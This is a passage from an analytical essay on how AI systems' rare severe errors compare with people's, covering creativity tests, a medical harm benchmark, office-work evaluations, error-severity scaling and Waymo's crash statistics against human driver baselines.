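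Thirty seconds is also a short time for people to think and type. In *Time-on-task and instructions help humans to keep up with AI*, Carolus, Koch and Feng (2025) repeated the test with 50 people. They gave another 50 people two minutes per object and told them that the number of ideas counted as well as the quality. Against this second group, the chatbots' lead in best ideas was no longer statistically significant, but a group of 50 is too small to show that people and chatbots did equally well.

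### Where the models' advantage ended

A much larger comparison used the Divergent Association Task, which asks for ten words that are as different from each other as possible. A program represents each word by a vector $v$, a list of numbers based on the contexts in which the word appears. With $N$ words, the score is

$$100\left(1 - \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(v_i, v_j)\right),$$

so words with unrelated meanings score higher. Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, compared 500 answers from each of a range of models with the answers of 100,000 people.

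Several models beat the human average. GPT-4, set to choose words more randomly, had a mean score of 85.6, higher than 72% of the human scores. But no model in the comparison, which covered releases up to June 2025, matched the average of the top half of people. If human scores follow a normal curve, that average is at the 79th percentile, so the highest model mean was somewhere between the 72nd and 79th percentiles.

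This comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues chose the top half of people by the same scores they then averaged, but did not select the better half of the models' answers. The top half therefore includes people who were lucky that day, just as the best of 21 models includes luck. If two attempts by the same person had a correlation of 0.7, the top half's average on a second attempt would fall to about the 71st percentile, close to where GPT-4 was.

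The rank also depends on the setup. *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models* (Chen and Ding, 2023) placed GPT-4 above 96% of people on the same task. Chen and Ding used a different human sample and had GPT-4 always choose the most likely next word, which gives essentially one list. Conflicting results are common in this field, and *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) attributes them largely to differences in method.

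There is little sign that newer models have raised the limit. Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, tested 35 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found that scores rose with model size, but by less and less. Their fitted curve peaks at around 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and then falls, though the sizes of the OpenAI and Anthropic models are guesses. They compared the models only with the human mean, so it is still unknown whether any of them would beat the top half of people.

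It is also unclear how much a high score on this task means for a language model. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle, 2026) included two uncreative programs as controls, one that picks random words and one built to exploit the scoring rule. It also introduced a stricter version of the task that takes into account whether the words are appropriate. On this version, smaller models were often the most creative, while more advanced models gave more appropriate but less novel answers.

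The clearest figure for the upper tail comes from the alternate uses task. Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025), in *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?*, tested 14 models and found that all beat the average person, but only 0.28% of the models' responses matched the top 10% of human responses. At that rate, a user would need about 250 independent responses for an even chance of getting one that good, and would still have to recognise it. The real number is probably higher, because models repeat themselves. In the word task, GPT-4 included "microscope" in 70% of its lists, while the most common human choice, "car", appeared in 1.4% of human lists.

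## Medical advice and office work: how severe the errors are

A dull idea for using a box costs nothing, because the user can ignore it. Wrong medical advice may waste the price of a blood test or kill the patient, and an error rate counts both mistakes as one. If $\varepsilon$ is the share of tasks with an error, the average loss per task is

$$E[L] = \varepsilon \times E[L \mid \text{error}],$$

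and the error rate gives only the first factor. The average loss can also hide the tail, as the 100-task example in the first section showed. To compare the tails of AI and people, an evaluator has to grade every error by severity, on one scale for both sides. Two large studies from 2025, one in medicine and one in office work, graded the severity of AI errors, but neither reports how often people made the most serious kind.

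### Consultations graded for harm

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, measured the harm that could result if a doctor followed a language model's advice. They started from electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care physician asks a specialist about a patient. They altered details to protect privacy, and specialists then approved 100 cases, ten in each of ten specialties. Eight language models proposed good and bad actions for each case, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, and the researchers merged these into 4,249 options. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated every option from 1 to 9.

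| Rating of an action | What counts as an error | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Leaving it out | Severe |
| 8 | Leaving it out | Moderate |
| 7 | Leaving it out | Mild |
| 4 to 6 | Nothing, since the benefit is uncertain | None |
| 3 | Recommending it | Mild |
| 2 | Recommending it | Moderate |
| 1 | Recommending it | Severe |

An error counts as severe only if all three raters considered it severe. Otherwise it drops one level, so the published rates of severe harm are conservative in this respect.

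In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab and wanted to continue treatment. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 advised holding the next dose and consulting her oncologist and an allergist. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro advised giving protective drugs and then going ahead with the infusion at a slower rate. Wu and colleagues present this as the weaker answer.

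The first version of the study, from December 2025, covered 31 models. The best made at least one severe error in 8.7% of cases and the worst in 22.2%. A control that always recommended only reassurance did so in about 29%. In a revised version from 2026, the rates ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%, with 37% for a control that does nothing. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), a later framework for grading medical answers, reports that the revision covered 20 language models and four specialised clinical tools. The clinical tools, which search medical articles and guidelines before they answer, generally did better than the general-purpose models. The best rate fell by two thirds, but the revision also used a newer grading program, so some of the fall may not reflect better advice.

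Counting severe errors instead of cases changes the comparison with doing nothing. In the first version, OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4o mini each made about 40 severe errors over the 100 cases, more than the do-nothing control's 29. Since no model made severe errors in more than 22.2% of cases, these two averaged at least 1.8 in each case where they made any. They endangered fewer patients than the control did, but made more severe errors per endangered patient.

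The revision added ten variants of each case, changed in ways that should not affect the right advice. Results on versions of the same case correlate at 0.5 to 0.85, so by the earlier formula for correlated runs, the 1,100 items provide as much information as 116 to 183 independent items. If the best system's 2.9% rate came from three severe errors in 100 independent cases, its 95% interval would run from 0.6% to 8.5%.

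### Errors of omission

Omissions, such as failing to recommend a critical test, made up 76.6% of the models' severe errors in the first version and over 80% in the revision. The mix of actions on the list explains much of this. Omissions made up 63.9% of severe errors for a control that chose actions at random, about 13 percentage points less than the models' share in the first version.

The grading program also counts an action as missing if the answer only implies it. Many of the omissions concern counselling and follow-up, which a specialist might leave to the doctor who asked. Wu and colleagues therefore suggest that the harm rates describe what would happen if a doctor treated the answer as complete. Leaving out a test does not harm the patient if the doctor would order it anyway.

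A cautious model isn't necessarily safe, because omissions can cause serious harm. In the first version, OpenAI's o3-mini scored best on avoiding actions of uncertain benefit but worst on completeness, recommending every important action in only 28.2% of cases. Across models and teams of models, safety was highest at an intermediate level of restraint.

General test scores only partly predicted safety. The correlation between safety and accuracy on GPQA Diamond, the science test from the last section, was 0.61, which leaves about 63% of the variation in safety between models unexplained.

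### The missing rate for physicians

In the first version, ten internal medicine physicians answered 30 of the cases using internet searches and reference works but no AI. The best model scored 9.7 percentage points higher than the physicians on a safety index that combines mild, moderate and severe errors. The physicians scored 19.2 points higher than the weakest models.

This comparison sets the best of more than 30 models against the average of ten people, so the best model's lead probably includes some luck. It is also weak evidence about the tail, because a model could improve its index by making fewer mild errors. In addition, a third of the 30 cases were the ones on which the models did worst in each specialty, which would make the subset a biased sample for comparing rare failures.

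The revision replaced this comparison with a much larger randomised study. In April 2026, 101 physicians in general practice, internal medicine and emergency medicine each wrote management plans for six cases. They had no AI for two cases, a chat window with GPT-5.4 for two, and any resource they liked for the other two. The program that graded the models also graded the 606 plans. Access to AI improved the physicians' scores, although many hardly used it. Those who messaged GPT-5.4 sent an average of 1.8 messages per case, and sending more messages was not associated with better plans.

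The score in question is a severity-weighted $F_1$. Let $P$ be the share of a plan's recommendations that the experts considered appropriate and $R$ the share of appropriate actions that the plan includes, with a weight of 1 for mild, 8 for moderate and 24 for severe. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Suppose a case calls for four actions. Omitting one of them is a severe error, and omitting any of the other three is a moderate error. One physician makes only the severe error, and another makes all three moderate errors. Both plans have $R = 24/48 = 0.5$ and, if they contain nothing inappropriate, $P = 1$, so both score 0.67 even though only the first contains a severe error. Wu and colleagues also chose the weights because the ranking of models was stable at those values, and did not derive them from patients' outcomes.

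Neither version gives the physicians' rate of severe harm. The researchers should be able to calculate it, because 202 of the 606 plans come from the group without AI and the program graded each one action by action. If physicians made severe errors in 10% of those plans, the 95% interval would be about 6% to 15%, narrow enough to distinguish them from the worst models. If the rate were 3%, the interval would be about 1% to 6%, too wide to compare them with the best models.

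The study shows that physicians and GPT-5.4 make different errors. If the physicians had added every GPT-5.4 recommendation to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' actual plans or GPT-5.4's. Teams of AI models also benefited from differences in their errors. On average, a model improved another model's answer by 2.6 points more than it improved its own, but the gains depended on having a strong model review the answer last.

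### Catastrophic failures in office work

Medicine has long had scales for harm, but OpenAI's researchers had to make up a simpler one for office work. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected tasks from professionals in 44 occupations and tested models on 220 of them. These tasks take an expert about seven hours on average. Other professionals then compared each model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which, and picked the better one.

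A model can lose a comparison for many reasons. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, lost mainly because of formatting errors. More than half of the PDF files it made contained stray black squares. An improved prompt removed the squares, reduced other formatting errors and raised the win rate by 5 percentage points, but it did not necessarily make dangerous mistakes less common.

Patwardhan and colleagues therefore asked further experts to grade the severity of GPT-5's losses:

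| Rating of a losing GPT-5 result | Share of ratings |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic (harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud) | about 3% |
| Bad (unfit for use but not dangerous) | about 26% |
| Acceptable, but worse than the human result | about 48% |
| Better than the human result after all | about 23% |

GPT-5 won 39.0% of comparisons, so it lost at most 61%. Since 3% of losses were catastrophic, they made up at most $0.03 \times 0.61 = 1.8\%$ of its results, or about one in 55. The sample was probably small. If each of about 134 lost tasks had one rating, 3% would be four ratings, with a 95% interval from 0.8% to 7.5% of losses.

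The experts did not use this scale to grade the human work or the GPT-5 results that won. Some of the professionals' work may also have been catastrophic, and a GPT-5 result could have beaten a poor human one and still been dangerous. In a fair comparison, experts would rate a random sample of all the human and AI results, including both wins and losses, without knowing which were human.

The missing human rate matters for the paper's cost estimates, which leave out catastrophic mistakes. A human expert's work costs $361 per task on average and GPT-5's less than a dollar. If $K$ is the cost of a catastrophe and $h$ the human rate of catastrophes, using GPT-5's work unchecked stops saving money when

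$$K > \frac{360}{0.018 - h}.$$

If people never make such mistakes, the limit is about $20,000. At a human rate of 0.9% it is about $40,000, and at 1.8% or more there is no limit, because GPT-5 would be no more dangerous than the people it replaced. (This ignores the cost of work that is merely bad.)

An expert's review costs $86 per task. It would pay for itself if the reviewer catches the catastrophic errors and each would otherwise cost more than about $4,800. But Wu and colleagues warn that people are more likely to accept errors from a system that is usually right.

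### A slope for severity

Two models with the same error rate can differ in how often they make severe errors. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) looked for such differences among 21 open-weight models. The models answered up to 10,000 factual questions in eight fields, including law, history and finance. Other language models graded each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 in steps of 0.5. The wrong year for a major event scores 2, the wrong law in answer to a legal question scores 3, and an invented court case scores 4. The study had no human group, so it can compare models only with each other.

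Wang summarises the tail with a formula that seismologists use for earthquakes. If $N(M \ge m)$ is the number of errors with a severity of at least $m$, then

$$\log_{10} N(M \ge m) = a - bm.$$

The slope $b$ describes how quickly errors become rarer as they get worse. Each extra point of severity divides their number by $10^b$, which is 10 for a slope of 1 and about 3 for a slope of 0.5. A small slope therefore means a heavy tail. To estimate it, Wang takes all errors from some starting severity $m_{\min}$ upwards and calculates their average severity $\bar m$:

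$$\hat b = \frac{\log_{10} e}{\bar m - m_{\min} + 0.25}.$$

The 0.25, which is half a step on the scale, corrects for the rounding of scores. If errors of at least 2.5 have an average severity of 2.75, the slope is $0.434/0.5 = 0.87$.

The 21 models form 210 pairs. With what Wang calls human-consensus scores, 85 of those pairs have error rates within 5 percentage points of each other and slopes whose 95% intervals don't overlap. With the automatic judges' scores, 31 pairs do. The human validation study that the paper describes covers only 519 answers from 15 models, about 35 per model, which is too few to estimate each model's slope precisely.

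Wang's main example is DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B, which have almost the same error rate but slopes of 0.655 and 1.122. The slopes suggest that DeepSeek-V3.2 has much the heavier tail. The paper's own counts of severe errors, based on the judges' scores for about 4,000 questions, don't support this:

| Model | Error rate | Slope | 2.0 or worse | 2.5 or worse | 3.0 or worse | 3.5 or worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
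| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58.7% | 0.655 | 694 | 110 | 43 | 5 |
| Ministral-14B | 58.6% | 1.122 | 1,000 | 183 | 43 | 8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.7% | 1.001 | 958 | 250 | 98 | 5 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 59.2% | 1.052 | 563 | 108 | 33 | 3 |

(The last four columns give errors per 10,000 answers.)

DeepSeek-V3.2 has no more errors than Ministral-14B at any of these levels, and clearly fewer at 2.0 and 2.5. The slopes are misleading because the fitting procedure sets a different starting severity for each model. In the run with all 10,000 questions, DeepSeek-V3.2's slope covers all 5,548 of its errors, from 0.5 upwards, while Ministral-14B's covers only the 231 errors from 2.5 upwards. When Wang also starts Ministral-14B's fit at 0.5, the slope is 0.534, smaller than DeepSeek-V3.2's.

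The choice of starting point reverses another of Wang's findings. Larger models tend to have heavier tails when each model has its own starting point (a rank correlation of −0.56 between size and slope), but lighter tails when all models share a starting point of 1.5 (+0.84).

The other two models in the table are better evidence that models with equal error rates can have different tails. Llama-3.1-8B has three times as many errors of severity 3 or worse as Qwen3-Next-80B, although their slopes are nearly equal. A slope describes only the shape of the tail, and the number of severe errors also depends on its height, $a$. Wang also compared the rates of severe errors directly and, after correcting for multiple tests, found 58 pairs of models with similar error rates but significantly different rates of errors at severity 3 or worse. This test does not require a slope or starting point, but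 it does rely on the judges.

### Judges that see too many severe errors

To check the judges, a human expert graded 100 of the same answers. The judges flagged every answer the expert considered severe (2.5 or worse), but only 18% of the answers they flagged were severe. The published rates are consistent with two real severe errors and nine false alarms. On those counts, the judges detected two out of two severe errors, which is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 16%.

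False alarms are a bigger problem when measuring the tail than when measuring the average, because severe errors are so rare. The judges wrongly flagged about 9% of the answers without severe errors. At that rate, they would flag 11.0% of the answers from a model that makes severe errors in 2% of its answers, and 10.1% from a model that makes them in 1%. The first model makes severe errors twice as often, but its flagged rate would be only about 9% higher than the second's.

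Judges that score some models more harshly than others could also create differences that don't exist. For each of 17 models, Wang checked 20 answers that the judges had scored 2.0. Overall, 33.5% of these scores were too harsh, ranging from 15% to 55% across models. With only 20 answers per model, chance alone would produce about that range, so the check can't show whether the judges were equally strict with every model. The judges did tend to score correct but long-winded answers too harshly.

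Other automatic judges have similar trouble. *No-Harm-Jury* cites a study by Nasser in which language models grading absolute scores had an agreement of about 0.04, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The grading program in the medical study agreed much better with physicians, at 0.80, compared with 0.78 between physicians. Its task was easier because physicians had fixed the severity of every action in advance, and the program only had to decide whether an answer included that action.

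### Ranking models by their worst results

Given reliable severity scores, an evaluator can compare whole tails without fitting a slope. The second-order dominance test of Nitsure and colleagues does this with the running totals described in the first section. For model $i$, let $T_i(p)$ be the total loss in the worst share $p$ of its results, which is $p$ times the CVaR. The violation ratio

$$v_{ij} = \frac{\int_0^1 \max\left(0,\, T_i(p)-T_j(p)\right)^2 dp}{\int_0^1 \left(T_i(p)-T_j(p)\right)^2 dp}$$

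is 0 if model $i$ dominates model $j$ and 1 if $j$ dominates $i$. To rank several models, the evaluator averages each model's ratios against all the others and puts the model with the lowest average first.

Take three invented models. Model A errs often but cheaply, B rarely but expensively, and C lies between them.

| Model | Share of tasks with an error | Loss per error | Mean loss | Average violation | Rank |
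|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 1 | 0.20 | 9% | 1 |
| B | 2% | 9 | 0.18 | 42% | 2 |
| C | 10% | 3 | 0.30 | 99% | 3 |

A dominates C, so $v_{AC} = 0$. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because B has the larger running total up to the worst 18% of results and A has the larger one beyond that. The claim that A dominates B is 17% violated, and the reverse claim is 83% violated. A therefore ranks first, although it makes ten times as many errors as B and has a slightly higher mean loss.

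To allow for chance in real data, Nitsure and colleagues resample the results 1,000 times and estimate how much the difference between two models' average violations varies. They then test each pair of models, dividing the usual 5% false alarm rate by the number of pairs. Twelve models make 66 pairs, so the rate for each test is about 0.08%. A points system combines the pairwise results into one ranking.

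In one application, five open models were tested for toxic language. Each model completed about 20,000 prompts, half toxic and half harmless, ten times each, and a program rated the completions on six measures, including insults and threats. MPT-30B ranked first, followed by the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, then Falcon-40B, and finally the 70-billion version of Llama 2. Among the three Llama 2 models, the larger ones ranked worse. When the program rated each prompt together with its completion, Falcon-40B rose from fourth to second, while the first and last places stayed the same.

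To combine several measures, Nitsure and colleagues replace each score with its percentile among all the models' results, then take a geometric mean. An output at the median on seven measures and at the 0.1st percentile on the eighth gets 0.23, compared with 0.5 if it were at the median on all eight, so one very bad score counts heavily. But percentiles use only the order of the results, so the worst output gets the same value however harmful it is. An evaluator with harm scores for each medical case could skip this step and apply the test directly to those scores, comparing physicians alongside the models.

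## Self-driving cars: which human driver is the standard

The medical and office studies graded AI errors by severity but published no matching rate for people. Road safety researchers have such a rate, because US police have long recorded the worst injury in each reported crash, but they don't agree on which human driver to use as the standard. The driving population includes people who are drunk, half asleep or looking at a phone. A self-driving car can look excellent compared with that population but only fair compared with an alert driver who slows down near a school.

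Researchers and regulators mainly use three standards:

| Standard | Human driver | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Average crash rate | Everyone on the road, including impaired drivers | Crashes per mile, whatever led to them |
| UN Regulation 157 | A "careful and competent" driver with fixed reaction times | Whether a driver could have avoided a given collision |
| NIEON (non-impaired, eyes on the conflict) | A sober driver who is always watching the right spot | The same, with reaction times that depend on the situation |

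Most of the evidence is about Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project and now runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Waymo publishes its mileage, which most of its competitors don't, so outsiders can calculate its crash rate. It also designed NIEON.

### A reaction time that starts with surprise

UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, uses a calculation to model a careful and competent driver. When another car cuts in, the modelled driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. At 60 km/h, the car travels about 19 metres in that time. The automated system must prevent any cut-in collision that this driver could have prevented.

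Fixed reaction times are easy to check, but Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) argue in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* that they predict real reactions poorly. People react sooner and brake harder when another vehicle looms up quickly. It is also often unclear when the reaction time should start. Suppose a car begins to creep out of a side road and is plainly pulling out 1.5 seconds later. The reaction time could start at either moment. At 40 mph, that choice shifts the point where braking begins by 27 metres, which can easily determine whether the model driver crashes.

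NIEON starts the clock when the driver should be surprised. Scanlon and colleagues, who all work at Waymo, define surprise as a gap between what a road user expected and what happens. The driver in the example expects the other car to wait. Its first movements are weak evidence against that expectation, and the evidence grows as the car keeps coming. In outline,

$$t_{\text{response}} = t_{\text{surprise}} + r,$$

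where $t_{\text{surprise}}$ is the moment when events begin to contradict the expectation and $r$ depends on how the situation develops. A driver who runs a red light at speed contradicts the expectation almost at once, so $r$ is short. It is longer for the creeping car. Waymo's researchers fitted the timing to recorded crashes and near-crashes in which the drivers had their eyes on the road. A second part of the model then brakes and steers.

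Real drivers are attentive on most trips and distracted or tired on some. NIEON includes only attentive driving, which removes much of the lower tail of human performance. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that no real driver is this consistent.

### Sixteen conflicts from fatal crashes

They tested the model on fatal crashes from a ten-year period in Waymo's service area in Chandler, Arizona. They reconstructed each crash in a simulator and replaced a driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake with Waymo's software. They left out crashes in which another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind, since the car in front can do little about those. In 16 of the simulations, the Waymo car entered a conflict that required urgent braking or steering, and they then tested NIEON in the same 16.

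Waymo's system avoided 12 of the 16 collisions (75%), and the NIEON model avoided 10 (62.5%) and made five of the other six less severe. Waymo's system reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 84% for NIEON.

With only 16 conflicts, the 95% intervals for the share of collisions avoided are wide, at 48% to 93% for Waymo's system and 35% to 85% for NIEON. Scanlon and colleagues also report that Waymo's system had the lower injury risk in every conflict, so it must have avoided every collision that NIEON avoided, plus two more. If the two were equally good, Waymo's system would still do better in both of those conflicts a quarter of the time. The injury figures are stronger evidence, but they come from Waymo's simulation of its own product.

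Until a conflict begins, Scanlon and colleagues have NIEON drive exactly as the Waymo car did, at the same speed and in the same position. The test therefore measures only how well each driver escapes a conflict. A Waymo car can't score worse than NIEON for approaching too fast, because NIEON approaches just as fast.

### The Santa Monica crash

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo taxi hit a child outside an elementary school in Santa Monica during the morning drop-off. The child had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered at most minor injuries. According to Axios' *Robot vs. human*, Waymo reported that its car had braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. In Waymo's computer model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Waymo said the difference demonstrated its system's safety benefit.

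Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for decades, objected that a careful and competent driver would have slowed down amid the chaos of a school drop-off, or taken another route, and so would not have needed to brake so hard. He told Axios that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. Koopman's standard is therefore more demanding than the one in UN Regulation 157, whose fixed reaction times cover only what a driver does after the danger appears.

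Waymo's own speeds show how much the approach matters. Under constant braking $a$ over a distance $d$,

$$v_{\text{impact}}^2 = v_{\text{approach}}^2 - 2ad.$$

The Waymo car braked from 17 mph to about 6 mph, so $2ad$ was about $17^2 - 6^2 = 253$. The same braking over the same distance would have stopped a car approaching at $\sqrt{253}$, or about 16 mph. The modelled human brakes from 17 mph to 14 mph, so $2ad$ is $17^2 - 14^2 = 93$, enough to stop a car approaching at about 10 mph. Both limits are slightly too low, because a slower car also travels less far before it starts to brake. A person with ordinary reactions who passed the school at 10 mph would therefore have stopped in time, even though Waymo's faster-reacting system, approaching at 17 mph, hit the child.

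This doesn't settle how fast a careful driver would have gone. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), asked Waymo to release its video, which would show what the child was doing before she ran out. NHTSA said it would look into whether the car had used appropriate caution in a school zone.

Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* (2026), a newsletter essay by an advocate of driving automation, argues that Koopman's standard is attractive but hard to apply. Two professional drivers may pass the same school at different speeds without either being at fault. If investigators decide what was reasonable only after a crash, they can always conclude that the car should have gone slower. Operators might respond by avoiding busy streets, and every delay in deployment leaves more miles to human drivers, some of whom are drunk. In Santa Monica,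 though, the double-parked cars, the crossing guard and the children on the pavement were all visible beforehand. The essay proposes fixed rules for such places, including school zones and construction sites, and full disclosure after crashes elsewhere. This division seems sensible because regulators can set a school-zone speed limit in advance much more easily than they can write a general definition of care.

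### The Reference Driver

In June 2026, Waymo announced the Reference Driver (ReD), a successor to NIEON developed with TU Delft, a Dutch university. ReD is based on active inference, a theory from neuroscience that treats behaviour as an effort to minimise surprise.

NIEON's main contribution was modeling when a driver reacts, whereas ReD simulates the whole response. ReD continually updates its estimates of what other road users intend, accounts for the uncertainty in those estimates, and selects braking, swerving or both. It also runs without human annotators or hand-written rules for each case, so Waymo could apply it to thousands of scenarios.

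ReD can anticipate a risk and avoid the conflict altogether, which is its most important addition for Koopman's objection. Waymo calls ReD a benchmark for a careful, competent driver. In principle, researchers could place ReD at the start of the school street in Santa Monica and see how fast it drives. But the announcement includes no such test, and no results comparing Waymo's cars with ReD. Waymo has released the research code under a non-commercial licence, so academics could run the test themselves.

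### Waymo's crash rates by severity

A different way to answer Koopman is to use crash rates, which include every crash regardless of how the car got into trouble. A car that approached schools too fast would hit more pedestrians over enough miles, which would raise its crash rate.

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with police records from the same cities, adjusted for the areas where its cars drive most. The intervals in the table are calculated from the crash counts implied by Waymo's percentages, without allowing for uncertainty in the human benchmark.

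| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | People, per million miles | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car (or the human driver's) | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% | 92% to 98% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

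Seven crashes injured pedestrians, 93% fewer than the 93 expected. The reduction was smallest for rear-end crashes, at 48%, and was 96% for crashes at intersections. Waymo's earlier *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type* (2025) found the same 96% reduction at intersections over 56.7 million miles, with an interval of 87% to 99%.

The last row of the table is based on only three crashes, where the human rate predicts about 58. Waymo counts a crash as serious only once a police report confirms it, and some reports may still be missing. Three more crashes would still leave a reduction of about 90%. Figures for single cities are much weaker evidence. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, but the human rate predicts only about two there, and human drivers would have had none about 15% of the time.

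These comparisons use the average driver. Waymo says this measures how its cars change safety on today's roads, which is a fair reason. Waymo can't calculate a crash rate for NIEON-like drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive while fully attentive.

An 82% reduction means that Waymo's rate of injury crashes is 18% of the human average, so a group of careful drivers would match it only if they crashed less than a fifth as often as the average driver. Excluding drunk drivers alone probably would not lower the human rate that far. As an invented example, suppose impaired people drive 2% of all miles and crash ten times as often per mile as the rest. The average rate is then $0.98 \times 1 + 0.02 \times 10 = 1.18$ times the sober rate. Compared with sober drivers, Waymo's reduction would fall from 82% to 79%.

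### What independent researchers found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, did its own comparison of Waymo and human drivers. Its preprint, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), covers about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo had to report even trivial contacts to NHTSA, while people often don't report real crashes to the police. The researchers therefore read each incident's description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. They counted doubtful cases, which biases the comparison against Waymo.

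That left 64 crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for people. The ratio is 0.32 (95% interval 0.25 to 0.40). Waymo cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than people did, but the interval is wide (63% to 98%) because there were only two such crashes. Other vehicles hit Waymo cars from behind 40% less often, but that difference could be due to chance.

The study's judgments are independent, but not all of its data is, since the mileage comes from Waymo and the companies wrote the crash descriptions. Its human benchmark is also much lower than Waymo's. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues estimate that human drivers have 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo estimates 6.71. Waymo adds an estimate of unreported crashes, which accounts for a factor of about 1.5 in the difference. Much of the rest is probably because Waymo gives more weight to the dense streets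 where its taxis work, while Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in the city, which is 90% below Waymo's benchmark but only 47% below the study's. The choice of streets can therefore matter more than the choice between average and sober drivers.

Another complication is that about half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample had nobody inside, so fewer people could get hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimates the size of this effect from crash reports that several companies filed with the federal government. Someone was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes in the comparison and 66% of the human ones. The share was 44% for driverless cars with passengers. Empty cars thus account for about 42% of the apparent gap in severity, though trips with passengers may also differ in route and speed.

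Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with an airbag deployment have fallen as much as injury crashes. This is a good argument for the overall reduction, but it is less helpful for serious injuries, because few crashes cause them and a crash of an empty car might have caused one if someone had been inside.

Jang's study compared the mix of crash types rather than crash rates, so it didn't need mileage. Among rear-end crashes above a minimum severity, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front 0.12 times for each time another vehicle hit them from behind, with an interval of 0.05 to 0.23. For human drivers the ratio is 1. This fits the IIHS result, but a mix of crash types can't show whether there were more or fewer crashes overall. Jang also used a language model to classify most crash descriptions, and it often failed to identify crashes in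 which the driverless car had struck the other vehicle. Jang used the coded contact areas instead for the rear-end ratio.

### Time and place

In July 2026, Waymo presented two further studies accepted by the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. According to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal*, drivers on surface streets in Memphis are involved in fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston. A national average would make Boston's streets look three times as dangerous as they are, and Memphis's a third as dangerous.

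Time of day matters almost as much. In Waymo's main cities, human crash rates between midnight and 4 a.m. are 2 to 5 times the overall average on weekdays and 2.5 to 6 times on weekends. Those hours account for 1.5% of human mileage, so they barely affect the average. Waymo's share of miles driven overnight is four times the human share, so a comparison that ignores time of day puts Waymo at a disadvantage.

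Waymo had 359 fewer injury crashes over 127 million miles than human drivers would have had, based on benchmarks matched by time and place. The hours between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. accounted for 189 (53%) of that difference.

Matching by hour corrects for darkness, but it also changes the human drivers in the comparison. A larger share of them are drunk or exhausted at 2 a.m. than at noon, so the time-matched benchmark is further from a careful driver than the daytime average is. The time-matched benchmark is reasonable for a city that wants fewer crashes, because those are the people on the road at that hour. A passenger choosing between a Waymo and a sober taxi driver needs a different comparison, but Waymo says no public data give crash rates for taxi or ride-hailing drivers.

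### Why deaths take so long to measure

None of these figures shows whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people. Driving in the United States causes about one death per 100 million miles. By the rule for clean trials, a fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death for 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. With one death, it would need about 474 million miles, and with two, about 630 million.

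A safe fleet can easily fail a test that requires 300 million miles without a death. With half the human death rate, it would have a 22% chance of passing. Even with a tenth of the human rate, it would fail about one time in four. After every major software change, it is also unclear whether the earlier miles still count. Waymo pools data from different releases to have enough.

The required mileage depends on what is counted. Teoh and colleagues counted vehicles involved in fatal crashes, so a two-car crash with one death counts twice. They found 4,895 of these vehicles in 222 billion miles of human driving, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, about 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough. Waymo had no fatal crashes in their sample, but human drivers would average only 1.1 over the same distance and would have none a third of the time.

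Waymo's 271.3 million miles come closer to an answer. At the IIHS rate, human drivers would have been involved in about six fatal crashes over that distance. Waymo does not list deaths separately, but it reports three crashes with serious injury or death, so at most three of the crashes counted so far were fatal. At the human rate, three or fewer fatal crashes would occur by chance about 15% of the time. Waymo says it can't yet show a statistically significant difference in deaths.

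### Vance's argument about human reliability

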